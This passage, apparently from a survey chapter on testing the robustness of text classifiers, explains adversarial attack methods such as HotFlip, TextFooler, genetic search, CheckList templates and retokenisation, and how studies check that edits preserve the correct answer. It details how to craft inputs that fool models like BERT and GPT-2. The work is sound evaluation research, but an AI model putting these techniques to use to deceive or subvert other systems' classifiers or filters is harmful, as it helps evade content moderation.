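where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the two letters at that position. Suppose the slopes at the last letter of "mood" are 0.3 for "d", 0.5 for "n" and 1.1 for "P". Changing "d" to "n" should then raise the loss by 0.2, and changing it to "P" should raise it by 0.8, so HotFlip prefers "P". In a real example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, "mooP" changed the predicted topic of a news report about Soweto from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%.

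One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for every symbol at every position. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing each replacement separately would take 13,800 runs. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the most promising sequences of edits at each step (beam search) and recalculates the slopes for each. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change up to 10% of the characters in news articles, a classifier that reads single characters misclassified more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence.

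HotFlip needs access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work on a model that only returns outputs. It also starts from scratch for every text, which *White-to-Black* (2019) lists as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks. That paper trains a second model on HotFlip's edits to produce such edits itself.

The estimate can also be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a letter is a much larger one. Chan and colleagues applied the same idea to whole tokens, but used the gradient only to make a shortlist and then tried every candidate on it. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average loss per token after the attack was 8.9 with one candidate on the shortlist and 11.7 with 100, so the edit with the highest estimate was often not the most harmful one.

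HotFlip found far fewer failures when Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to replace words in film reviews. They required each new word to have a vector similar to the original's and the same part of speech, and they allowed at most two replacements. HotFlip succeeded on 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. The strict limits may explain this low figure more than the classifier's robustness does.

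### Greedy search: TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which needs only the model's predicted label and its confidence in each label, not its gradient.

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the confidence in the gold answer falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label. Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
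2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 words with similar vectors. The vectors come from the counter-fitting method, to keep antonyms off the list.
3. Remove candidates with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
4. Try each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, return the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the confidence most, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next word.

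This example uses the review "the film was charming and funny", whose gold answer is "positive". The model answers "negative" when its confidence in "positive" is below 0.50. The scores below are invented.

| Text given to the model | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| the film was charming and funny | 0.92 |
| the film was and funny | 0.61 |
| the film was charming and | 0.70 |
| the was charming and funny | 0.90 |
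| the film was delightful and funny | 0.93 |
| the film was lovely and funny | 0.90 |
| the film was quaint and funny | 0.64 |
| the film was quaint and amusing | 0.58 |
| the film was quaint and comical | 0.46 |
| the film was quaint and laughable | 0.15 |

Deleting "charming" lowers the confidence by 0.31, deleting "funny" by 0.22 and deleting "film" by only 0.02, so the search starts with "charming". It rejects the candidate replacement "enchant" because it is a verb. None of the other three candidates changes the label, so the search keeps "quaint", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "funny". Both "comical" and "laughable" now change the label. The search returns "the film was quaint and comical" because that sentence is closer to the original. A person still has to judge whether the new sentence is as favourable as the original before counting this as a failure.

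The search took 13 queries: one for the original, six for deletions (including three function words that the table omits) and six for candidates. If "film" also had three candidates, there would be 4³ − 1 = 63 altered reviews to choose from. Jin and colleagues report averages of 166 queries for BERT on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on IMDB reviews of about 215 words.

The search is efficient because it never revisits a choice, but this means it can miss failures. Once it has chosen "quaint", for example, it can't find a failure that requires "lovely" in the same place. Like any method that replaces words one for one, it also can't shorten or reorder a phrase.

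The inputs a search finds are also specific to the model under attack. Jin and colleagues took perturbed IMDB reviews that had fooled two older kinds of network and gave them to BERT, which classified 88% to 90% of them correctly. A tester comparing models' resistance to attack therefore has to run a new search on each model.

### Genetic search and the choice of permitted edits

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic search, which keeps many altered versions of a text at once. It starts with 60 versions, each with one randomly chosen word replaced by a synonym. If none of them fools the model, the search keeps the best and replaces the other 59. It makes each new version from two existing ones, favouring those that have brought the model closer to the wrong answer. Each word comes from one of the two at random, and the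 search then replaces one more word. This continues for up to 20 generations. A version containing "lovely" can survive alongside one containing "quaint", so the genetic search can reach combinations that a greedy search has discarded.

Like TextFooler, the genetic search needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It fooled an IMDB classifier on 97% of the reviews the classifier had originally labelled correctly, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline. This comparison overstates the advantage of the genetic search, however, because the baseline chose words at random instead of starting with the important ones.

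*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares search methods more fairly by allowing each one the same set of edits. The table shows the attack success rate against BERT on short film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Embedding synonyms are words with similar vectors, and HowNet and WordNet are databases of word meanings.

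| Search | Embedding synonyms | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy, all words tried at every step | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |

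The genetic search used about three times as many queries as beam search but had a higher success rate in only one of the 15 combinations of model, data and permitted edits.

The permitted edits affected the success rate much more than the search method did. Every search succeeded on about a fifth of the reviews with embedding synonyms and on about half or more with HowNet. In its original settings, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on the same kind of review from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. Yoo and colleagues used the same word ranking but required much closer similarity, and their success rate was 17%. An attack's name therefore has to refer to its limits on edits as well as its search method. *TextAttack* (2020), for instance, lists the genetic attack with a 20% cap on the share of words it may change.

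The two studies appear to disagree about the value of ranking words. Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy after the attack was 11.5% with ranking and 68.3% with a random order, but in the table the order makes little difference. This is probably because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words constant, while Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue until it had tried every word. Ranking helps an attack succeed with few changes, but it matters less when the search can keep going. It still raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9% on long Yelp reviews with HowNet.

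All these searches can show that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful search doesn't rule one out. A failure may require edits that the search doesn't permit, or a sequence of permitted edits that it didn't try.

### Rewriting by rules or by a language model

Some failures follow a pattern that applies to many texts. According to Jin and colleagues, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for such patterns in 2018 by paraphrasing sentences through translation into another language and back. When a paraphrase changed a model's answer, they turned the difference between the two sentences into a general rule, called a semantically equivalent adversarial rule, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". They then checked how many other answers the rule changed. Jin and colleagues report that human evaluators rated the resulting adversarial examples above those that people had written.

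This method needs no access to the model beyond its answers. Most of the work is in producing the paraphrases and having people review the rules, but a good rule is then easy to apply to any text. A rule is also more useful to a developer than a single failure, because it identifies a wording that repeatedly causes trouble. The method will miss failures that depend on one unusual sentence.

A language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence, and can change its length and grammar, for example by turning "the movie was good" into "I enjoyed this film". The tester doesn't need to know anything about the model under test and only has to generate one text per version. However, the meaning can change, as in Casadio and colleagues' example of the rephrased question. Fluent rewrites are also unlikely to contain the typos, fragments and dialect of real users unless the tester asks for them. Some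 test sets use narrower rewriting, such as PAWS, which swaps words to make sentence pairs that look alike but may differ in meaning.

### Templates and CheckList

A tester can write new texts that target a particular skill instead of editing existing ones. CheckList, a method and software tool introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), does this with templates. The tester lists words for each blank, and the tool generates every combination. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." produces "I didn't love the food." The tool can also use a language model to generate candidate words for a blank. For "I really ___ the flight.", the candidates included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts them by sentiment.

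CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor.", which shouldn't come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, such as a typo or a different city name.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for example, shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

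The last two types need no gold answers for the original texts, because they compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three types on BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on SST-2 for sentiment and on QQP for duplicate questions.

| Task and type of test | Edit or example | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
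| Sentiment, minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Sentiment, invariance | Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Sentiment, directional | Add a negative phrase | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Duplicates, minimum functionality | "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "... before 10pm?" | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Duplicates, invariance | Swap two neighbouring characters | 18.2% | 12.0% |
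| Duplicates, directional | Change a name in one question only | 35.1% | 30.1% |

The same typo changed about three times as many answers in the duplicate-question tests as in the sentiment tests. This fits the "doctro" example, but the texts also differed, as the sentiment tests used tweets about airlines.

Some of these failures were hard to predict from ordinary accuracy. BERT scored 91.5% on SST-2 sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, and each failed at least 90% of these tests.

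These percentages don't estimate how often a model fails in use. All the sentences from one template have the same structure, so 500 of them may reveal little more than ten would. RoBERTa failed 0% of the tests from a template about life "before becoming" and "after becoming" something, but 34.4% of the other tests of "before" and "after". Some failures also come from the labels a model has learned. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences, but it had learned only the labels positive and negative.

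CheckList needs only the model's outputs, and the main resource it uses is people's time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours each to test BERT on duplicate questions. Participants without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, compared with 5.5 for those given a list of language skills to consider and 6.2 for those also given templates. Most of the increase came from the list, even though templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198. The method can't reveal a weakness that nobody thinks to test, and Ribeiro and colleagues say it isn't suitable for worst-case security problems.

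### Edits written by people

People can also edit real texts by hand, with more freedom than a template allows. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set around a text x as any sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct answer for x′, d is some measure of distance between texts, and ε is a limit on it. This resembles the ball in the definition of local robustness, except that every text has its own gold answer. An editor can therefore change "the movie was good" to "the movie was hardly good" and expect a different label. The contrast sets for IMDB contain reviews that people edited in this way to reverse the sentiment. A long review may state its verdict several times, so the editor may have to change more than one passage.

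A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every text in the set right. Consistency is therefore a worst-case measure and can be lower than average accuracy on the same texts.

The people who edit the inputs for a contrast set don't need to know anything about the model, and the finished set can be used to test any model. But each edit takes skilled labour, so contrast sets tend to be small. They also reflect their editors' ideas of what is difficult, so they will miss failures that a person would never think to test for, such as a response to one particular misspelling.

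### What the edits do inside a model

All these methods use the model's output to assess an edit. Chan and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. They made six kinds of random edit to 300 Wikipedia passages and gave them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table covers the smallest GPT-2. "Change in output" is the share of the model's continuation, from 0 to 1, that differs from its continuation of the clean text. "Loss" measures how low a probability the model gave each token on average, and it was 3.92 for clean text.

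| Edit | Change in output, 5% rate | Change in output, 30% rate | Loss, 5% rate | Loss, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard slips | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

At a rate of 30%, random characters changed the output most, but random tokens caused the highest loss. Character edits have a large effect partly because their rate is measured in characters, and changing 5% of a text's characters damages far more than 5% of its words.

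In GPT-2, character edits and keyboard typos changed the layers' activations the most relative to clean text, while shuffling changed them much less. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a typo often splits a word into more tokens, so the activations at a given position may belong to different words in the clean and perturbed text. Shuffling and replacing tokens don't have this problem, because they leave the number of tokens unchanged.

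For those two edits, Chan and colleagues also tested GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They took one head's output on the clean text, inserted it into the model's run on the edited text, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Heads that promote copies of the tokens they attend to tended to repair more, with a correlation of 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. This doesn't prove that copying is the reason, since those heads may have more influence in general.

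They also used gradients to choose replacement tokens, with their version of HotFlip, and compared these with random tokens put in the same randomly picked positions. At a rate of 5%, GPT-2's loss was 5.38 with the chosen tokens and 4.81 with the random ones. At 30%, the losses were 11.03 and 8.52. Random tokens caused a little over 60% of the increase in loss that chosen tokens did. The chosen tokens also changed GPT-2's internal activity more at the 30% rate, and they produced a higher loss in all six models.

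Both kinds of edit changed the same positions, so this experiment isolates the effect of choosing the replacements. It doesn't measure the benefit of also choosing the positions, which mattered a great deal in Jin and colleagues' test with a fixed share of changed words. The edits didn't have to preserve the meaning, and the models weren't performing a sentiment, paraphrase or translation task, so the gap may differ in size on those tasks.

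### Changing the tokens without changing the text

A typo changes both the visible text and the way the tokeniser divides it. Jain and colleagues changed only the division, a method they call retokenisation. For example, a model might normally receive "probable" as one token, but if its vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able", it can be given those two tokens instead. Retokenisation requires access to the model's token input, which a service that accepts only text doesn't provide.

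Models cope fairly well with retokenised text, although ordinary training shows them only the standard division into tokens. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B, an open model, a passage in unusual tokens followed by the same passage in standard ones. The first copy lowered the model's average prediction loss on the second from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). The model had evidently identified the two as the same text. As training progressed, retokenisation changed the model's internal activity less and less in every layer except the last, and so did typos.

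Unusual tokens still made many of the short programming problems in HumanEval harder for the version of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions, and more retokenisation did more harm. Qwen3-8B performed almost as well with unusual tokens as with standard ones, while the gap was much larger for Gemma and Pythia models. A change of tokens can therefore cause failures even when every character stays the same. Typos still harmed the byte-level model in Altıntaş and colleagues' experiment, so changed characters can cause failures even in a model that doesn't group them into larger tokens.

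It is harder to say how much of a typo's harm comes from the changed text and how much from the changed tokenisation. On HumanEval, OLMo-2 solved more problems with typos than with retokenised prompts. Jain and colleagues conclude that much of the effect of typos comes from the changed text, which can lead the model to different solutions. But the two edits weren't equally strong. Retokenisation made the prompts longer than typos did, so it probably broke the text into more pieces. The typos also appeared only in each problem's written description, not in the surrounding code. A closer comparison would apply both edits to the same words and match the number of extra tokens.

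## Checking that the correct answer has not changed

A search for adversarial examples stops as soon as the model's output changes, but sometimes the output should change because the edit has changed the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched its label from positive to negative. Few readers would take the new sentence as praise, so BERT's new label was right. An attack success rate based on the old gold answer still counts it as a failure, which makes BERT look less robust than it is. If an attack changes the output for 80 of 100 reviews, but the edit reversed the sentiment in 50 of those, the model has failed on only 30.

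*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that edits to images hardly ever change the correct answer, because a picture that looks the same nearly always shows the same thing. In text, anyone could "defeat" a good sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful", but this changes the correct answer too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also requires that an edit leave the "should-be" output unchanged, and notes that few of the attacks it reviews took this into account.

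Preserving an input's meaning usually preserves the correct answer, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues define a successful attack in two parts. Let F be the model, x the original text and x′ the perturbed one. The attack succeeds if

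G(F, x′) is true, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true

G is the attacker's goal, such as getting a wrong label, and each C is a constraint on the edit. The paper sorts the constraints into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
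| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A tester can measure the overlap between two texts with a similarity score such as chrF, or with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

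Only the semantics constraint ensures that the correct answer stays the same. The ungrammatical "Shall I compares thee" asks the same question as the original, so a model that handles it differently has still failed. The other constraints matter in some uses and not in others. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated PDF know it has been altered and don't mind if it shows. Attacks also differ in which constraints they impose. Those that misspell words don't require correct grammar, and those that paraphrase whole sentences set no limit on overlap, so their success rates measure different things.

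### The 2020 test of two attacks

TextFooler and the genetic attack are both designed to meet all four constraints. To test whether they do, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and had paid online workers rate each one ten times. The workers saw the two versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In earlier surveys, people had rated how "similar" the texts were, which favours any pair that shares most of its words.

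Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4, meaning "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so a single rating is weak evidence about a single edit. But both averages combine many ratings and are well below 4.

The attacks also broke other constraints. A grammar checker found more errors in the perturbed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". Workers asked whether short film reviews were real or altered by a computer were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

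TextFooler has filters for meaning, but their thresholds were too loose. Morris and colleagues tightened them until people agreed that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors of the whole texts, switched to a different model for computing those vectors, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. They did not change the search. The table shows the results against BERT.

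| Measure | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, including two that test whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the fall came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold. The rate was 15.0% without the grammar check, so bad grammar had contributed little to TextFooler's success.

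The remaining failures are convincing. For example, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label from negative to positive. The strict filters stop most bad edits, but they also block some valid ones. In one blocked edit, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film", which is about equally lukewarm, and BERT changed its label from negative to positive with 87% confidence. Because such failures are left out, 13.9% is closer to a lower limit on BERT's failures than to an estimate of them.

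### Does the sentiment survive?

For a sentiment classifier, the correct answer has not changed if the edited text has the same sentiment as the original. Xu and colleagues checked this for three attacks on a classifier of short Yelp reviews: HotFlip, TextFooler, and TYC, a gradient-based method that also swaps words. They ran each attack at two strengths, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 90% and about 70%, and sampled 50 edited reviews per attack and strength. Workers judged the sentiment of each edited review without seeing the original.

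Xu and colleagues conclude that all the methods "cheat" to some extent by flipping the sentiment. They also claim that attacks preserve less of the sentiment as they get stronger, but this fits TYC better than HotFlip and TextFooler. With those two, the workers agreed with the original label more often at the higher strength.

People don't do better than these programs under the same rules. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB reviews by replacing single words. The participants could see which words affected the classifier most, and they saw its response after every change. They succeeded on 86% of reviews when any replacement was allowed, but on only 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment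 of these edited reviews and of the same 170 reviews edited by four attack programs. Two of the programs were BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and SememePSO, which takes them from HowNet.

| Who made the edits | Classifier fooled | Sentiment preserved in those cases | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | about 28% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | about 33% | 3,558 |
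| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | about 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | about 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | about 82% | 140,956 |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. The ratings did not show a difference in naturalness between the programs' edits and the successful human edits that kept the sentiment. People needed far fewer queries than the programs, though this count excludes the queries used to produce the display of influential words.

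The 92% for TextFooler is hard to reconcile with the 13.9% that Morris and colleagues found on IMDB with strict filters. The classifiers differed, but the larger reason is probably that the 92% measures whether the sentiment stayed the same, while the strict filters check whether the meaning did. In one of the reviews, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". The sentence no longer means the same thing, but raters still gave the whole review the most negative score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. RoBERTa wrongly classified it as positive.

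A filter that requires the meaning to stay the same would discard this genuine failure, but a check that the gold answer still holds would keep it. The strict filters of Morris and colleagues therefore probably discard many real failures on long reviews. In a single sentence, a changed word is more likely to change the correct label, because there is less surrounding text to establish the sentiment.

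### Adversarial GLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a fixed test set with gold answers checked by people. They ran a range of attacks on GLUE's development data for five tasks, including sentiment (SST-2) and paraphrase (QQP). The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. An edit had to fool all three, and a word-level edit could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original gold answer.

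The table shows what happened to the successful word-level attacks, averaged over five attack methods.

| Outcome | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because it didn't fool the other models | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| Removed because it changed too many words | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Removed because fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Removed because the annotators chose a different label | 3.9% | 4.7% |
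| Kept | 10.4% | 5.0% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, because most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. The annotators rejected just over half of the examples they saw for SST-2 and about two thirds for QQP, which is still a serious error rate for edits that had already passed an automatic filter.

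The rejection rate also depended on the kind of edit. For SST-2, the annotators rejected about 22% of the misspellings they reviewed, which came from an attack called TextBugger, and 63% of TextFooler's synonym swaps. Readers can usually still recognise a misspelled word, whereas a supposed synonym may express a different judgement.

Some doubt remains about the examples that were kept. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label on 87% of the SST-2 examples, but the selection rule already required four of the five annotators to agree, so the figure could hardly have been below 80%. The finished test set of 4,978 items also includes texts from other sources, such as CheckList's templates, that didn't go through this filtering.

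Models trained on the ordinary GLUE data did badly in 2021. All figures are accuracies.

| Model | SST-2, clean | SST-2, AdvGLUE | QQP, clean | QQP, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 33.0% | 90.7% | 37.9% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.5% | 92.0% | 57.1% |
| T5 | 95.5% | 60.6% | 90.8% | 63.0% |
| ALBERT | 95.2% | 66.8% | 92.3% | 56.4% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 57.9% | 92.3% | 60.4% |

Most texts in the set were chosen because BERT and RoBERTa models got them wrong, which is why BERT did worse than a coin toss. Its score therefore can't be used to estimate how often BERT fails on edited text in general. The filtering shows that the remaining labels are mostly correct, but it doesn't show that such texts are common.

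More recent scores are difficult to compare with these. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested over 120 language models and reported a single adversarial robustness score for each, the average of its results on AdvGLUE and a later set, AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) describes AdvGLUE++ as the output of attacks such as TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO. One model scored 56.9 out of 100, while another with the same architecture, trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs, scored 2.6. T5 also averaged 56.9 over all five AdvGLUE tasks in 2021, but it had been trained on those tasks and was tested on a different mix of items.

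Deniz and colleagues attribute the score of 2.6 to the imitation training, which they say made the model brittle. Guessing would score between a third and a half on these tasks, so many of the model's outputs may have contained no usable label. If so, the score is weak evidence of how the model handles edited text.

The main test set is hidden, and developers have to upload a model to have it scored, which is impractical for commercial models. The public part has only 148 sentiment items and 78 question pairs, so one question pair changes the score on that task by 1.3 percentage points. This part has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen it in training.

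### Language models as judges of meaning

Having five annotators check each text is a lot of work when a tester wants thousands of new edits, so testers now often ask a language model whether the meaning has changed. What the model checks depends on its instructions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a language model to compare two versions of a question. Each version must imply the other, the new one may not leave out key information or add irrelevant information, and both must have the same correct answer. The last condition makes the model check the answer directly instead of inferring from the meaning that it is unchanged.

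*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is an IBM tool that offers 68 named edits in 11 families and applies one at a time. Edits that don't need a language model always give the same result for the same text, settings and seed. The tool is meant to make results comparable, since two studies that both report on "typos" may have made quite different edits.

Tran also measured how well the edits preserve meaning, using an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare 313 pairs of original and edited text three times each. The share judged to have the same meaning was 1.00 for three families of edits: formatting (such as doubled spaces), normalization (such as replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones) and padding (such as blank lines around the text). It was 0.74 for word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms. Edits to characters, such as look-alike letters or missing vowels, and edits that put an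 emotional appeal before the text scored low. The average was 0.67 over all the edits meant to preserve meaning and 0.15 over those that change the task or add hidden instructions, so the model's judgments do distinguish the two groups.

A high approval rate shows little if the edits barely changed the text, so Tran paired the judge with edit distance, scaled so that identical texts score 0. The median was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts had changed. Tran rejected sentence-vector similarity as a second measure because it largely tracked the judge's approvals, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation for edit distance was −0.37. Tran calls this nearly independent, but the judge still tended to approve fewer edits as they got larger.

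Edit distance only helps us avoid counting unchanged inputs as evidence of robustness. It can't show that the judge was right about whether the correct answer stayed the same. Changing "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good" reverses the gold answer, but it adds four characters, counting the space, for a scaled distance of about 0.18. That is more than the median for character edits and less than the distance for most rewrites.

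Tran's reading of the low scores is also too generous. He treats the judge's approval as evidence that an edit preserves meaning, but when the judge rejects character edits, he says that a reader would still recover the meaning and that the low score is by design. Either the judge is wrong about these edits, or they don't belong among the meaning-preserving ones. The data can't settle which, because they come from only six input texts, and Tran says they aren't a validated ranking of the edits.

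The judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a plain error. The paper prints only this opening, but it is hard to see how a question that starts this way could have the answer "Paris".

The paper also gives examples of such edits changing a model's answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a model correctly described skin as flexible but chose "brittle" when the question was changed to "Whaft best describeSS skin?" In a question about which item is not a form of precipitation, replacing "of" with "off" changed the answer from wind to snow. The judge had approved all twelve edits of this kind that Tran lists.

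Average accuracy can hide these changes, because an edit also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 percentage points over 1,172 questions, yet around fifty answers changed in each model. For instance, thirty new errors and twenty corrections would produce that loss.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

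A language model used as a judge may misread the same texts as the model under test. Suppose that 100 reviews contain typos that would not confuse a human reader, and a classifier gets 20 of them wrong. Because of the same typos, the judge wrongly labels 15 of those 20 reviews as changed in meaning, and they are removed from the test. The measured failure rate is then 5 in 85, or about 6%, when the true rate is 20%.

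A similar problem arises when the judge and the classifier both miss the same word. If "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good" and both models miss the "not", the judge marks the meaning as unchanged, and the classifier's unchanged "positive" counts as a success. Here too, the model looks more robust than it is. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's can also make the model look less robust than it is. For example, if the judge accepts "baffling" as a substitute for "riveting", the classifier's correct change of label counts as a failure.

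Xu and colleagues found a related weakness when they used BERT to judge whether edited reviews were acceptable English. It rated sentences that were close to word salad as very acceptable, and they replaced it with a different measure. That test concerned fluency, not meaning, and today's judges are much stronger than BERT. But adversarial search amplifies any weakness in a judge, because it tries many edits and keeps those that the judge accepts and the model gets wrong. Even if the judge rarely makes errors, they can account for a large share of the edits that are kept.

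Tran chose a judge different from the models that answered the questions. This lowers the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it, since most language models read text as tokens and learn from much the same sources. For the same reason, two judges may agree and both be wrong. A better check is for people to review a sample of the judge's decisions for each kind of edit, including some it rejected, because shared blind spots would hide failures among the rejected pairs.

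### Are strict filters realistic?

Real attackers don't follow these rules. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that research on small, hard-to-notice changes doesn't reflect real security concerns. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter doesn't mind bad grammar as long as the target understands the insult. Careless writers also make grammatical mistakes and don't limit their typos to a set number. On this view, the fall from over 80% to under 20% partly reflects how many changes the testers ruled out.

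In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from existing attacks and concluded that the attacks are impractical where humans check the text. According to the 2019 survey, a grammar checker can also catch many of them. But many systems process text that nobody reads first, and a system that rejected all ungrammatical text would reject text from many ordinary users.

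The objection shows that a tester should require grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion only where the use calls for them. The correct answer must still stay the same, since the sender of an abusive message needs it to remain abusive, and a customer whose complaint contains typos is still complaining. However, the objection does challenge the use of very high similarity scores as a proxy for this requirement. BERT's low failure rate under the strict filters shows that it mostly withstands swaps between near-synonyms, but an attacker can also misspell the key word or rephrase the whole sentence, and the filters exclude both from the search.

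## Sentiment: accuracy under attack and proven bounds

Most research on attacks and proofs for text has used sentiment tasks, particularly IMDB reviews. A single label is easy to score, and labeled data are easy to collect because people who review a film also rate it. Most synonym swaps also don't change the label of a long review, as the raters in the study by Mozes and colleagues found.

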